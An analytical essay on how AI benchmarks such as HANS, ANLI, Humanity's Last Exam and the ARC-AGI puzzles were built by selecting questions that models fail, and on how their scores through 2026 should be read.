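The low scores reflected real weaknesses as well as selection. Bowman and Dahl agreed that models at the top of the rankings failed badly on simple examples of the skills those rankings were supposed to measure. One such test, HANS, contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The nurse beside the pilot laughed" does not mean that the pilot laughed. In experiments by Le Bras and colleagues, a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI got only 28% of one group of these pairs right. The builders of HANS chose such pairs to catch a suspected shortcut, so the 28% is a poor estimate of the model's accuracy on typical sentences. The result does show that the model was relying on overlapping words, so its 92.6% on SNLI was not proof of human-level reading.

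Training on filtered data could also improve models. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that remained after a milder filter, and its score on the same HANS pairs rose from 28% to 46%. Nie and colleagues added the ANLI data to RoBERTa's training, and its score on a separate test of reasoning about numbers rose from 62% to 81%. Other researchers had built both tests, so the gains did not come only from practice on the same kind of trick question.

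Training on difficult questions had limited benefits. Bartolo and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on 10,000 questions written to defeat RoBERTa and another on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the first scored 72 and the second 83, on a scale that gives partial credit. The loss disappeared when they added the difficult questions to the full SQuAD training set.

In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, a talk to other researchers, Bowman calls adversarial data collection promising for training models and studying their behavior, but "unfixably broken" as a way to make test sets.

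### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman, who had helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, argues that researchers often overcorrect by describing the best current systems as much less capable than they are. He calls this underclaiming. His main example is how researchers cited a 2017 result by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who showed that a simple algorithm could fool the leading models, though not people, by adding misleading text to SQuAD passages. Later papers kept citing the result as a fact about AI in general. For example, an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

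By then the models had changed. Bowman compared the best model from the 2017 study with two later ones on ordinary SQuAD and on Jia and Liang's two altered versions. The scores include partial credit.

| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First altered version | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second altered version | 50 | 72 | 77 |

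On the first altered version, the gap to a perfect score shrank from 61 points to 31 in two years. Changing the passages still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, but it had lowered ReasoNet's by 42, so a paper that quoted the 2017 result in 2020 made the weakness look about twice as bad as it was.

Ordinary publishing delays had a similar effect, because a reader who compared the latest successes with the latest published failures was comparing different generations of models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analyzed language models at a 2021 conference, NAACL. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its limits was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, it was two years. Ten papers are a small sample, but models could improve substantially over gaps that long.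 On SuperGLUE's test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance when it had only a few examples to learn from, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Bowman's third complaint is about tests such as ANLI. However capable a model is, it scores 0% on a test built from its own failures. Bowman points out that a person could also score 0% on a test built from questions where they disagree with the majority label, as even careful readers sometimes do. He concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Yet he found papers that cited ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the questions were chosen.

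This argument is sound for the test score but applies less to the error rate during collection, such as ANLI's 18%. That rate gives some information about a model, although it also depends on the writers' skill and persistence.

Bowman gives two main reasons why underclaiming is harmful. A company that can see its system working will stop trusting researchers who say it doesn't, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper does not measure either harm. Its examples show that misleading claims were published, but not how common they were or how many readers believed them.

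The cause of underclaiming is also disputed. Bowman presented it largely as a reaction to hype, while stressing that hype was real and harmful too. When he posted a draft on an online forum about AI alignment, one commenter agreed that the cited papers were wrong but doubted this explanation. The commenter wrote that researchers in fields with no hype do the same thing, because a new method looks better when the existing ones look bad and because they copy citations without checking them. Some of the papers Bowman criticized described a failing of language models and then presented a model meant to fix it, which is hard to explain as an attempt to dampen enthusiasm. Bowman replied that an earlier draft had made much the same point as the commenter, and that he had chosen the kinder explanation partly to keep the trust of the researchers he was criticizing. He admitted that it was somewhat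 too charitable. If the commenter is right, underclaiming would continue even if the hype died down.

Whatever the motive, Bowman argues that a paper reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next generation and fix its failures, so a report of a failure is more likely to be out of date.

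## Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam applies the method behind ANLI to frontier models. Academic specialists wrote the questions, which had to stump some of the strongest models of late 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025, when leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center and helped create MMLU, has said he got the idea from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests were too easy.

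The exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and mathematics makes up 41% of it. Every question has a short answer that a program can mark. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organizers describe their procedure in the 2025 preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* and in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version they published in Nature. It worked like this:

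1. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got in could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.
2. Before submitting a question, the writer had to test it on several frontier models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images.
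3. If the question called for a written answer, every model had to get it wrong. On multiple-choice questions one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess.
4. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check.
5. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the writers improve their questions, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organizers and expert reviewers then approved the final set.

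Scale AI's launch page for Humanity's Last Exam gave the total as 3,000 questions. Later corrections reduced the public set to 2,500. The organizers also keep a private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

Only about 19% of the attempts led to a question that got past the models. A single right answer was usually enough to block a question, so the average model's score on the attempts was probably somewhere between 25% and 81%. If six models each had a 25% chance of answering a question, and their successes were unrelated, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. If all six knew exactly the same answers, each would need to be right about 81% of the time to block as many questions. This range is rough, partly because writers could change a question and try again, but even 25% is about three times the best score that any of these models got on the finished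 exam.

### The launch scores

The table separates the filter models, which were used to select the exam's questions, from the other models. The scores are for the corrected set of 2,500 questions.

| Model | Filter model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
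| o3-mini | No | 13.4% (text-only questions) |

Three of the four filter models scored no higher than guessing would. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on those and leaving the rest blank would yield at most 4.8% on average.

The organizers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" because of how they selected the questions. They chose not to filter again to remove questions that models got right only through inconsistent answers. They also warn against reading much into small score increases near zero and say that the models' true minimum level on the exam remains unknown.

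DeepSeek R1 scored about the same as o1, although it was not used to filter the questions. The comparison is inexact because R1 cannot read images and answered only the text questions. Still, the similar scores suggest that weaknesses specific to o1 explain little of its low score. Another model was likely to miss questions that up to six models from three companies had already missed.

OpenAI released o3-mini about a week after the exam came out. It scored 13.4%, more than five points above o1, which raised the record by more than half. Some of that rise may reflect better reasoning, but o1 was at a disadvantage because it had been used to filter the questions, and the two models were scored on different sets of questions.

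### The gap between models and experts

*Humanity's Last Exam* presents the launch scores as evidence of a "significant gap" ("marked gap" in the Nature version) between AI and expert humans on academic questions with definite answers. This claim is hard to reconcile with the organizers' warning that the scores were low partly by design.

The exam has no human baseline, and no individual could be expected to do well on it. Whoever wrote the hummingbird question would probably struggle with the Palmyrene inscription. The "expert" in the comparison is in effect a group of nearly 1,000 specialists, each credited with the question they wrote. The selection rule therefore put the experts near 100% and the models near zero before anyone ran the finished test. The exam does support the narrower claim that, in late 2024, specialists could write thousands of questions in their own fields that none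 of the leading models answered correctly.

The organizers also plotted the models' scores on the exam beside their much higher scores on MMLU and other older tests, and took the difference as a sign that the exam was effective. The difference does show that the exam had room to measure improvement, but because of how the organizers chose the questions, it does not indicate how far the models were from expert knowledge.

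Publicity for the exam mostly left out this distinction. Scale AI's launch page described the questions as "revealing the gap between AI and human knowledge". The New York Times headlined its January 2025 article "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out", presenting a future pass as a warning sign. Reuters had come closer to describing the method in September 2024, when it reported in a headline that experts were preparing the exam "to stump powerful tech". The exam's name adds to the confusion because people usually take exams that somebody can pass. The organizers dropped the name from the title of their Nature paper and used the abbreviation HLE throughout.

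"Humanity's Last Exam" argues that a high score would show expert-level performance on academic questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do independent research or had reached artificial general intelligence. Many of the exam's questions test narrow facts, and the submission rules give trivia and local customs as examples.

### Scores with and without tools

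Later scores are hard to compare because testers use different rules. Some let a model search the web and run code, while others make it answer from memory and reasoning alone. Some use all 2,500 questions, and others use only those without images. Zoom, the video-call company, started *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* because people kept mixing these results. Zoom points out that Scale AI's official ranking focuses on models without tools.

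The first large jump in scores came from tools. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that every reported score was still below 30% in late June 2025. In July, Elon Musk's xAI announced Grok 4 Heavy, in which several AI agents work on a problem together. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gave its score as 44.4%, against 26.9% for Google's Gemini and 24.9% for OpenAI's o3, both also using tools. These were xAI's own results and had not yet appeared on the official ranking. On the text-only questions, xAI reported 50.7%.

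Scores without tools rose more slowly. In the organizers' own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 25.3%. Not every new model improved on the launch scores. Claude 4 Sonnet got 7.8%, slightly less than o1. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review from December 2025, quotes Artificial Analysis's result of 31.4% for GPT-5.2, which was then tied for first place on the company's overall index.

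In 2026 it becomes possible to compare the same model with and without tools. The scores without tools for GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 come from Scale AI's 1 May ranking. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview both ways. The score without tools for Claude Fable 5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* in August. That test uses the 2,158 text-only questions and takes one answer to each, and its description mentions no tools. The remaining figures are developers' own scores.

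| Model | Released | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 36.2% | 54.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 55.5% | 64.5% |

Scores with tools are 8 to 19 points higher, although only Mythos Preview's two scores come from the same tester. A difference that large can reverse an apparent trend. Comparing xAI's 50.7% from July 2025 with the top score on Scale AI's ranking in May 2026, 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, would suggest that AI had become slightly worse in ten months. The same confusion can arise with a single model. Agarwal and Jain found a published score of 64.7% for Claude Opus 5, but Artificial Analysis gave it 54.9%.

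Whether to allow tools depends on what the score is meant to measure. A researcher at work has a search engine, so the score with tools is closer to what a user would experience. The score without tools better reflects what the model itself knows and can work out, and it is the one to compare with the launch scores.

A model with web access may also find the answers online, since the questions have been public since January 2025. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another of its models read every transcript. It marked an answer wrong if the transcript confirmed that the model had retrieved it from such a site. Seeing the questions in training can also affect a model's score without tools, so the organizers list models released after the exam separately in their table.

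Safety rules can also lower scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 53% although it refused to answer 9% of the questions. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it attempted. Fable 5 has safeguards against dangerous requests in biology and chemistry, and some exam questions apparently triggered them. The 55.5% in the table is a combined score for two models, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could take over when the safeguards blocked a question.

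### A forecast of 50% by the end of 2025

The exam's organizers did not expect the low scores to last. In the preprint, they called it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. They gave no probability, but the claim was specific enough to check.

By the loosest standard, xAI passed the 50% mark early, reporting 50.7% in July 2025. That result used tools, several agents working together and only the text questions, whereas the organizers had tested single models without tools. Under conditions closer to theirs, GPT-5.2 scored 31.4% as the deadline approached. Mythos Preview passed 50% in Anthropic's own test in April 2026, a little over three months late. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the record of 53% came in June, nearly half a year late.

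The organizers, who built the test from questions that AI models got wrong, were if anything slightly too optimistic about how quickly models would pass it. The launch score of 8% did not lead them to underestimate progress, probably because they had watched scores on earlier benchmarks rise from near zero to near 100%, a history the preprint cites just before the forecast. Readers who saw only the 8% lacked this context, and the organizers' remark does not show what those readers expected.

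The Nature version, which appeared on 29 January 2026, four weeks after the deadline, omits the forecast. Its highest score is GPT-5's 25.3%, but by then Artificial Analysis had measured 31.4% and xAI had claimed 44.4% with tools. The journal had accepted the article in November, so this is the ordinary publishing delay that Bowman complained about. The article does direct readers to a website with newer results.

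Without tools, the score rose by 17 percentage points between o1 and GPT-5, over roughly eight months, and by 30 between GPT-5 and Fable 5, over roughly ten. Progress seems to accelerate in percentage points, but it was about steady, or a little slower in the second period, when measured by the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). The odds grew almost fourfold each time, from about 0.09 to 0.34 and then to 1.25. The calculation is approximate because o1 was a filter model and Fable 5 answered only text questions, with help from another model on some of them.

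### Wrong answers and corrected editions

Selecting questions that AI models fail tends to leave wrong answer keys in a test, and expert review only partly fixed this. Reviewers checked whether each question followed the guidelines, but the organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full because many subjects were so specialized.

Before the release, the organizers ran two audits of 200 questions each. They hired students from leading US universities to solve the questions, and the student, the question's author and the organizers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. In the first audit, the organizers found common faults, such as answers that depended on how a number was rounded, and they removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the exam. They now estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set.

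In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, estimated that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were likely wrong. The organizers commissioned their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and arrived at about 18%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes much of the difference to method. When the organizers counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected, their figure rose to 25%.

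They give several reasons for preferring the lower number. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some answers come from the contributor's own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. Other questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but outside reviewers had looked for one that was correct without qualification. These are reasonable grounds for using several reviewers, but an answer that rests on one person's unpublished experiment is a weak basis for marking a model wrong, even if that person is right.

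The dispute affects the total score less than the headline figures suggest. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam. A perfect model would lose about 5 points overall if 30% of the exam's answers in those subjects were wrong, and about 3 points if 18% were wrong.

Errors across the whole exam matter more, and their importance grows as scores rise. If every disagreement in the organizers' 15.4% estimate reflected an error in the answer key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. This would barely change the interpretation of o1's 8%. But Fable 5's 55.5% would be about 29 points below the real maximum instead of 44.5, so roughly a third of its apparent failures would be errors in the answer key.

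After the release, the organizers paid the public to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those that were easy to look up. This made the exam a little harder for models with tools, though the organizers found that scores stayed about the same. They later announced HLE-Rolling, an edition they would keep correcting and extending. The higher scores on the separately repaired version suggest that the official corrections left many errors in place.

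On 22 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the original questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The rise from Fable 5's 55.5% to Fable 5.2's 80.2% reflects both a newer model and a different selection of questions, so it does not measure how much the models improved between June and November. Measuring that would require running both models on the same edition.

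## The ARC-AGI puzzles

Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that almost nobody can answer outside their own field. The three ARC-AGI tests, published in 2019, 2025 and 2026, were instead designed around tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Their builders conclude that as long as such tasks are still easy to write, AI has not reached general intelligence, which is a larger claim than most benchmark builders make.

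### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill through built-in knowledge or training data. A program that has studied millions of chess games may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

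Measuring this requires tasks that nobody can prepare for. Chollet's puzzles therefore rely only on knowledge that he considered close to inborn in people, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist, rather than on language or facts.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions this definition. It presents efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

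### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

Each puzzle in the first test shows two to five pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In a simple example, the rule is that objects fall. Two people tried the hidden puzzles that the organizers used for scoring, and one solved 97% of them and the other 98%.

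AI made slow progress on these puzzles for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. By early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score had risen only to about 34%. Later that year a competition team reached 53.5% with a system that briefly trained itself on each puzzle's examples before answering.

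In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% with far more computing, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview model's training, according to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computing available and no direct training on the puzzles. It scored 53%.

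The December result therefore overstated what customers could soon use. But dismissing it as a stunt soon proved wrong, since ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as scoring 98.5% in June 2026.

### ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and colleagues began work on a second version in late 2021, three years before the o3 result, because they had found faults in the first. The entrants in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly with programs that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. The organizers had also reused the same 100 hidden puzzles in every competition and given out about 10,000 scores, which could help entrants tune their programs to those puzzles.

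ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the colored grids but usually combines several rules in a single puzzle or makes a rule depend on its context. One puzzle uses colored rectangles with holes as a key. The solver has to count the holes in each of the other shapes and give it the color of the rectangle with the same number.

This time the builders paid 407 members of the public to attempt candidate puzzles, and kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved some part of it within two tries. The builders could then say that people can solve all of the puzzles, though no individual had done so. People succeeded in 66% to 75% of their attempts, depending on how the builders averaged the results.

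This selection rule is the reverse of failure filtering, because keeping only puzzles that someone in a group has solved guarantees that the group's combined score starts at 100%. The ARC papers describe no equivalent rule for removing individual puzzles that a particular model had solved. Instead, the builders designed the test as a whole to be hard for AI, choosing kinds of rules they knew gave models trouble.

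In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 3%, at about $2.50 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own, at $0.81 per puzzle. It scored 54%, at about $30 per puzzle, when the company Poetiq added software that made it check and revise its answers. Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June 2026, above the average person's success rate, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November.

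Cheap systems also improved. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest for programs that work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, contest entrant Frieder (2026) describes a score of 87% on the public leaderboard from a compressed open model running on four graphics processors.

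Some of the rise probably came from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that a version of Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code for turning numbers into colors, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor ARC. A developer can also have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the same style, then train it on the successful solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this has raised scores on both of its grid tests, intentionally or not, but does not know by how much. Under Chollet's definition, skill gained this way counts for less because it comes from additional training data.

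### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. In a game called tu93, the player has to get through a maze and learn how to deal with its guards and moving patrols. The builders made the hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and unlike them, so that practicing on the public games would help less.

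*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports tests with 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the builders kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first try. Many of the games had six or more solvers, but a game that eight of the ten people failed could still qualify.

The score rewards finishing levels in few actions:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

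The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, not 50%, and testers stop it once it has taken five times as many. Later levels carry more weight, so the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total.

ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The scoring rule makes the AI score hard to interpret. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using five times as many actions as humans, would score 0.27%. If it finished those levels as efficiently as people, it would score 6.7%. The human score describes a group in which at least two people won each game, and an average member of the public would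 score less.

The test setup also kept scores low. At launch, ARC Prize gave models no tools and kept only their written replies between moves, so hidden reasoning was lost after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled the company in July. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, its score tripled. With these changes, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official setup.

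ARC Prize had reasons to be wary of added software. In its own trials, a program designed around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., July 2026) reported 99% on the public games with custom software, while the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.8%. But OpenAI's two settings were general features of its service, not strategies for these games.

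When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on 55 hidden games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% on the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, for about $19,000. The adapted run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. On the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models began to finish the games, and acknowledged that this had not happened.

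Both the model and the software around it contributed to Astra's score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the software. But on the standard setup, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, and similar settings had only tripled the older model's score.

The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between companies' models, but the adapted one is closer to what a customer gets. The adapted setup is also arguably better for comparing models with people, who remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

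| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 (standard) | ARC-AGI-3 (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | spring 2025 | 53% | 3% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In July 2026, the best AI solved over 90% of the puzzles in one version of ARC and under 10% in another, so a reader's impression of AI depended on which version a news story mentioned. The newest version usually gets the attention, and models do worst on it.

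### What the remaining tasks can prove

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the purpose of the whole series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, usually called AGI. The argument behind it runs as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence only if it can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.
2. If ordinary people pick up a task quickly and an AI system does not, there is a skill that the system acquires less efficiently than people do.
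3. Test builders can still easily write such tasks.
4. So AI does not yet have general intelligence.

The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quotes a statement from ARC Prize's team: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." In December 2024, Chollet said that people would know AGI had arrived when writing tasks of this kind became "simply impossible".

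The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it depends mostly on the definition of AGI. Because that definition demands *any* skill, a system that outperformed people in every profession but could not learn one simple card game would not qualify. Someone who defines AGI by the share of paid work it can do could accept every ARC result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach may tie intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle that the tests measure aptitude for those puzzles.

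Failing a task also doesn't necessarily show that a model learns inefficiently. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 failed games that it could finish once it kept its own reasoning, so its low score was partly due to the test setup. Benchmark builders have to rule out such causes before they can treat low scores as evidence of inefficient learning, and ARC Prize had not fully done so when it announced the 0.26% score.

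It is less clear now than it was in March that builders can still *easily* write such tasks. The best models score above 95% on both grid tests and have finished the games on the adapted setup. ARC Prize can still point to the standard setup, and other builders still collect everyday questions that models get wrong. But the argument depends on finding new examples each time models master the old ones, and the effort this takes also matters. If builders had to try hundreds of formats to find one that models fail, the premise would be much weaker than if their first idea worked.

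Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show how many tasks there are that people can learn but AI fails, or how much those tasks matter. One such task is enough for the argument, and ARC's builders search for them, so the tasks they find are not a random sample of what people can learn. To estimate how common the failures are, builders would have to report how many formats they tried and how many of those AI already handled.

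Judging how much a failure on ARC-AGI matters requires separate evidence, which supports different conclusions for different versions. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it was scoring below 10% on ARC-AGI-3, so failure at the games did not prevent valuable work. The first test supports ARC Prize better, because low scores on it did point to an important weakness. Scores stayed low through years of rapid growth in model size and rose when developers built models that reason step by step, an ability that soon proved useful in programming.

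*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people had to arrange o3's training on ARC-like questions. On this view, the significance of a pass depends on how many other skills general intelligence requires that are just as hard for AI and need training arranged by people, which the puzzle scores don't measure. If there are countless such skills, a pass shows that AI has acquired only one of them, but if there are few, it is a much larger step toward general intelligence.

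### Moving goalposts

Models had barely begun to do well on one ARC test when they scored near zero on the next. To critics this looks like moving the goalposts, or redefining success after someone has achieved it. The complaint is older than ARC. AI researchers have long spoken of an "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a feat, such as beating the world chess champion, as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. If every success is dropped from the definition of intelligence, AI can never meet it.

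Chollet's definition gives a principled reason to discount some successes. Skill at chess does not show general intelligence if it depends on knowledge and practice that are useless for anything else. He made this argument in 2019, well before AI could solve his puzzles, and it applies to any skill.

ARC Prize mainly replies that a new version measures a new ability. The grid puzzles test whether a solver can infer a rule from examples that someone else chose. The games also require players to explore, decide what to aim for and plan a series of actions. A low score on the games does not invalidate a high score on the grids, and ARC Prize still publishes scores for all three versions. The dates also support this reply, since work on ARC-AGI-2 began years before o3, and ARC Prize held a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, when models were still far from mastering ARC-AGI-2.

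ARC Prize also says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that top scores would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's result, which it called meaningful progress towards generalization. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and disputed claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

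This position is consistent because a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient, just as drivers must pass an eye test but also need other skills. ARC Prize is less careful about low scores. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the official ranking should help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". But if a score of 100% does not show that AI has reached general intelligence, a score of 0.26% cannot show how far away it is. Readers who took the launch scores as a measure of that distance would have expected a long wait, but the wait was about five months.

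The goalposts complaint may be stronger against the next version, ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027 and aim it at what the organization calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas. Unless the designers find a form of invention that ordinary people manage easily, the test will be hard for AI without being easy for people, and failing it would no longer show that AI lacks an ability nearly everyone has.

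## Tests of mistakes that people would not make

Some of the best-known evidence of AI's limits comes from single questions rather than benchmarks. In 2024, people shared screenshots of chatbots that found only two r's in "strawberry". Epoch AI mentions that in 2026 some models suggested walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Such answers spread because hardly anyone would give them, and because the same models can solve difficult math problems.

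People choose which of a model's answers to share, and few are interested in correct answers to easy questions. If a million people ask a question that the model gets wrong once in a thousand tries, about a thousand of them will see the mistake. Any of them can post a genuine screenshot, which shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

Researchers call this unevenness a jagged frontier because AI can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 typical consulting tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 finished about 12% more tasks and did them better than those without AI. On another task, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The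 researchers chose that task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the result shows that trusting AI too much can lead people to wrong answers, but not how often such tasks come up at work.

### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, whose name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. It tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe how they built it:

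1. They gathered widely shared posts about elementary AI errors from X and Reddit. With the help of a 500-question pilot set, they sorted the errors into 23 skills, such as counting objects and following formatting rules.
2. They wrote new "seed" questions for each skill. A seed had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries.
3. Each seed also had to pass three yes-or-no checks, for simplicity, relatability and "Shock Value". The last meant that a failure had to look absurd in a model that is so capable elsewhere. In all, 321 seeds met every requirement.
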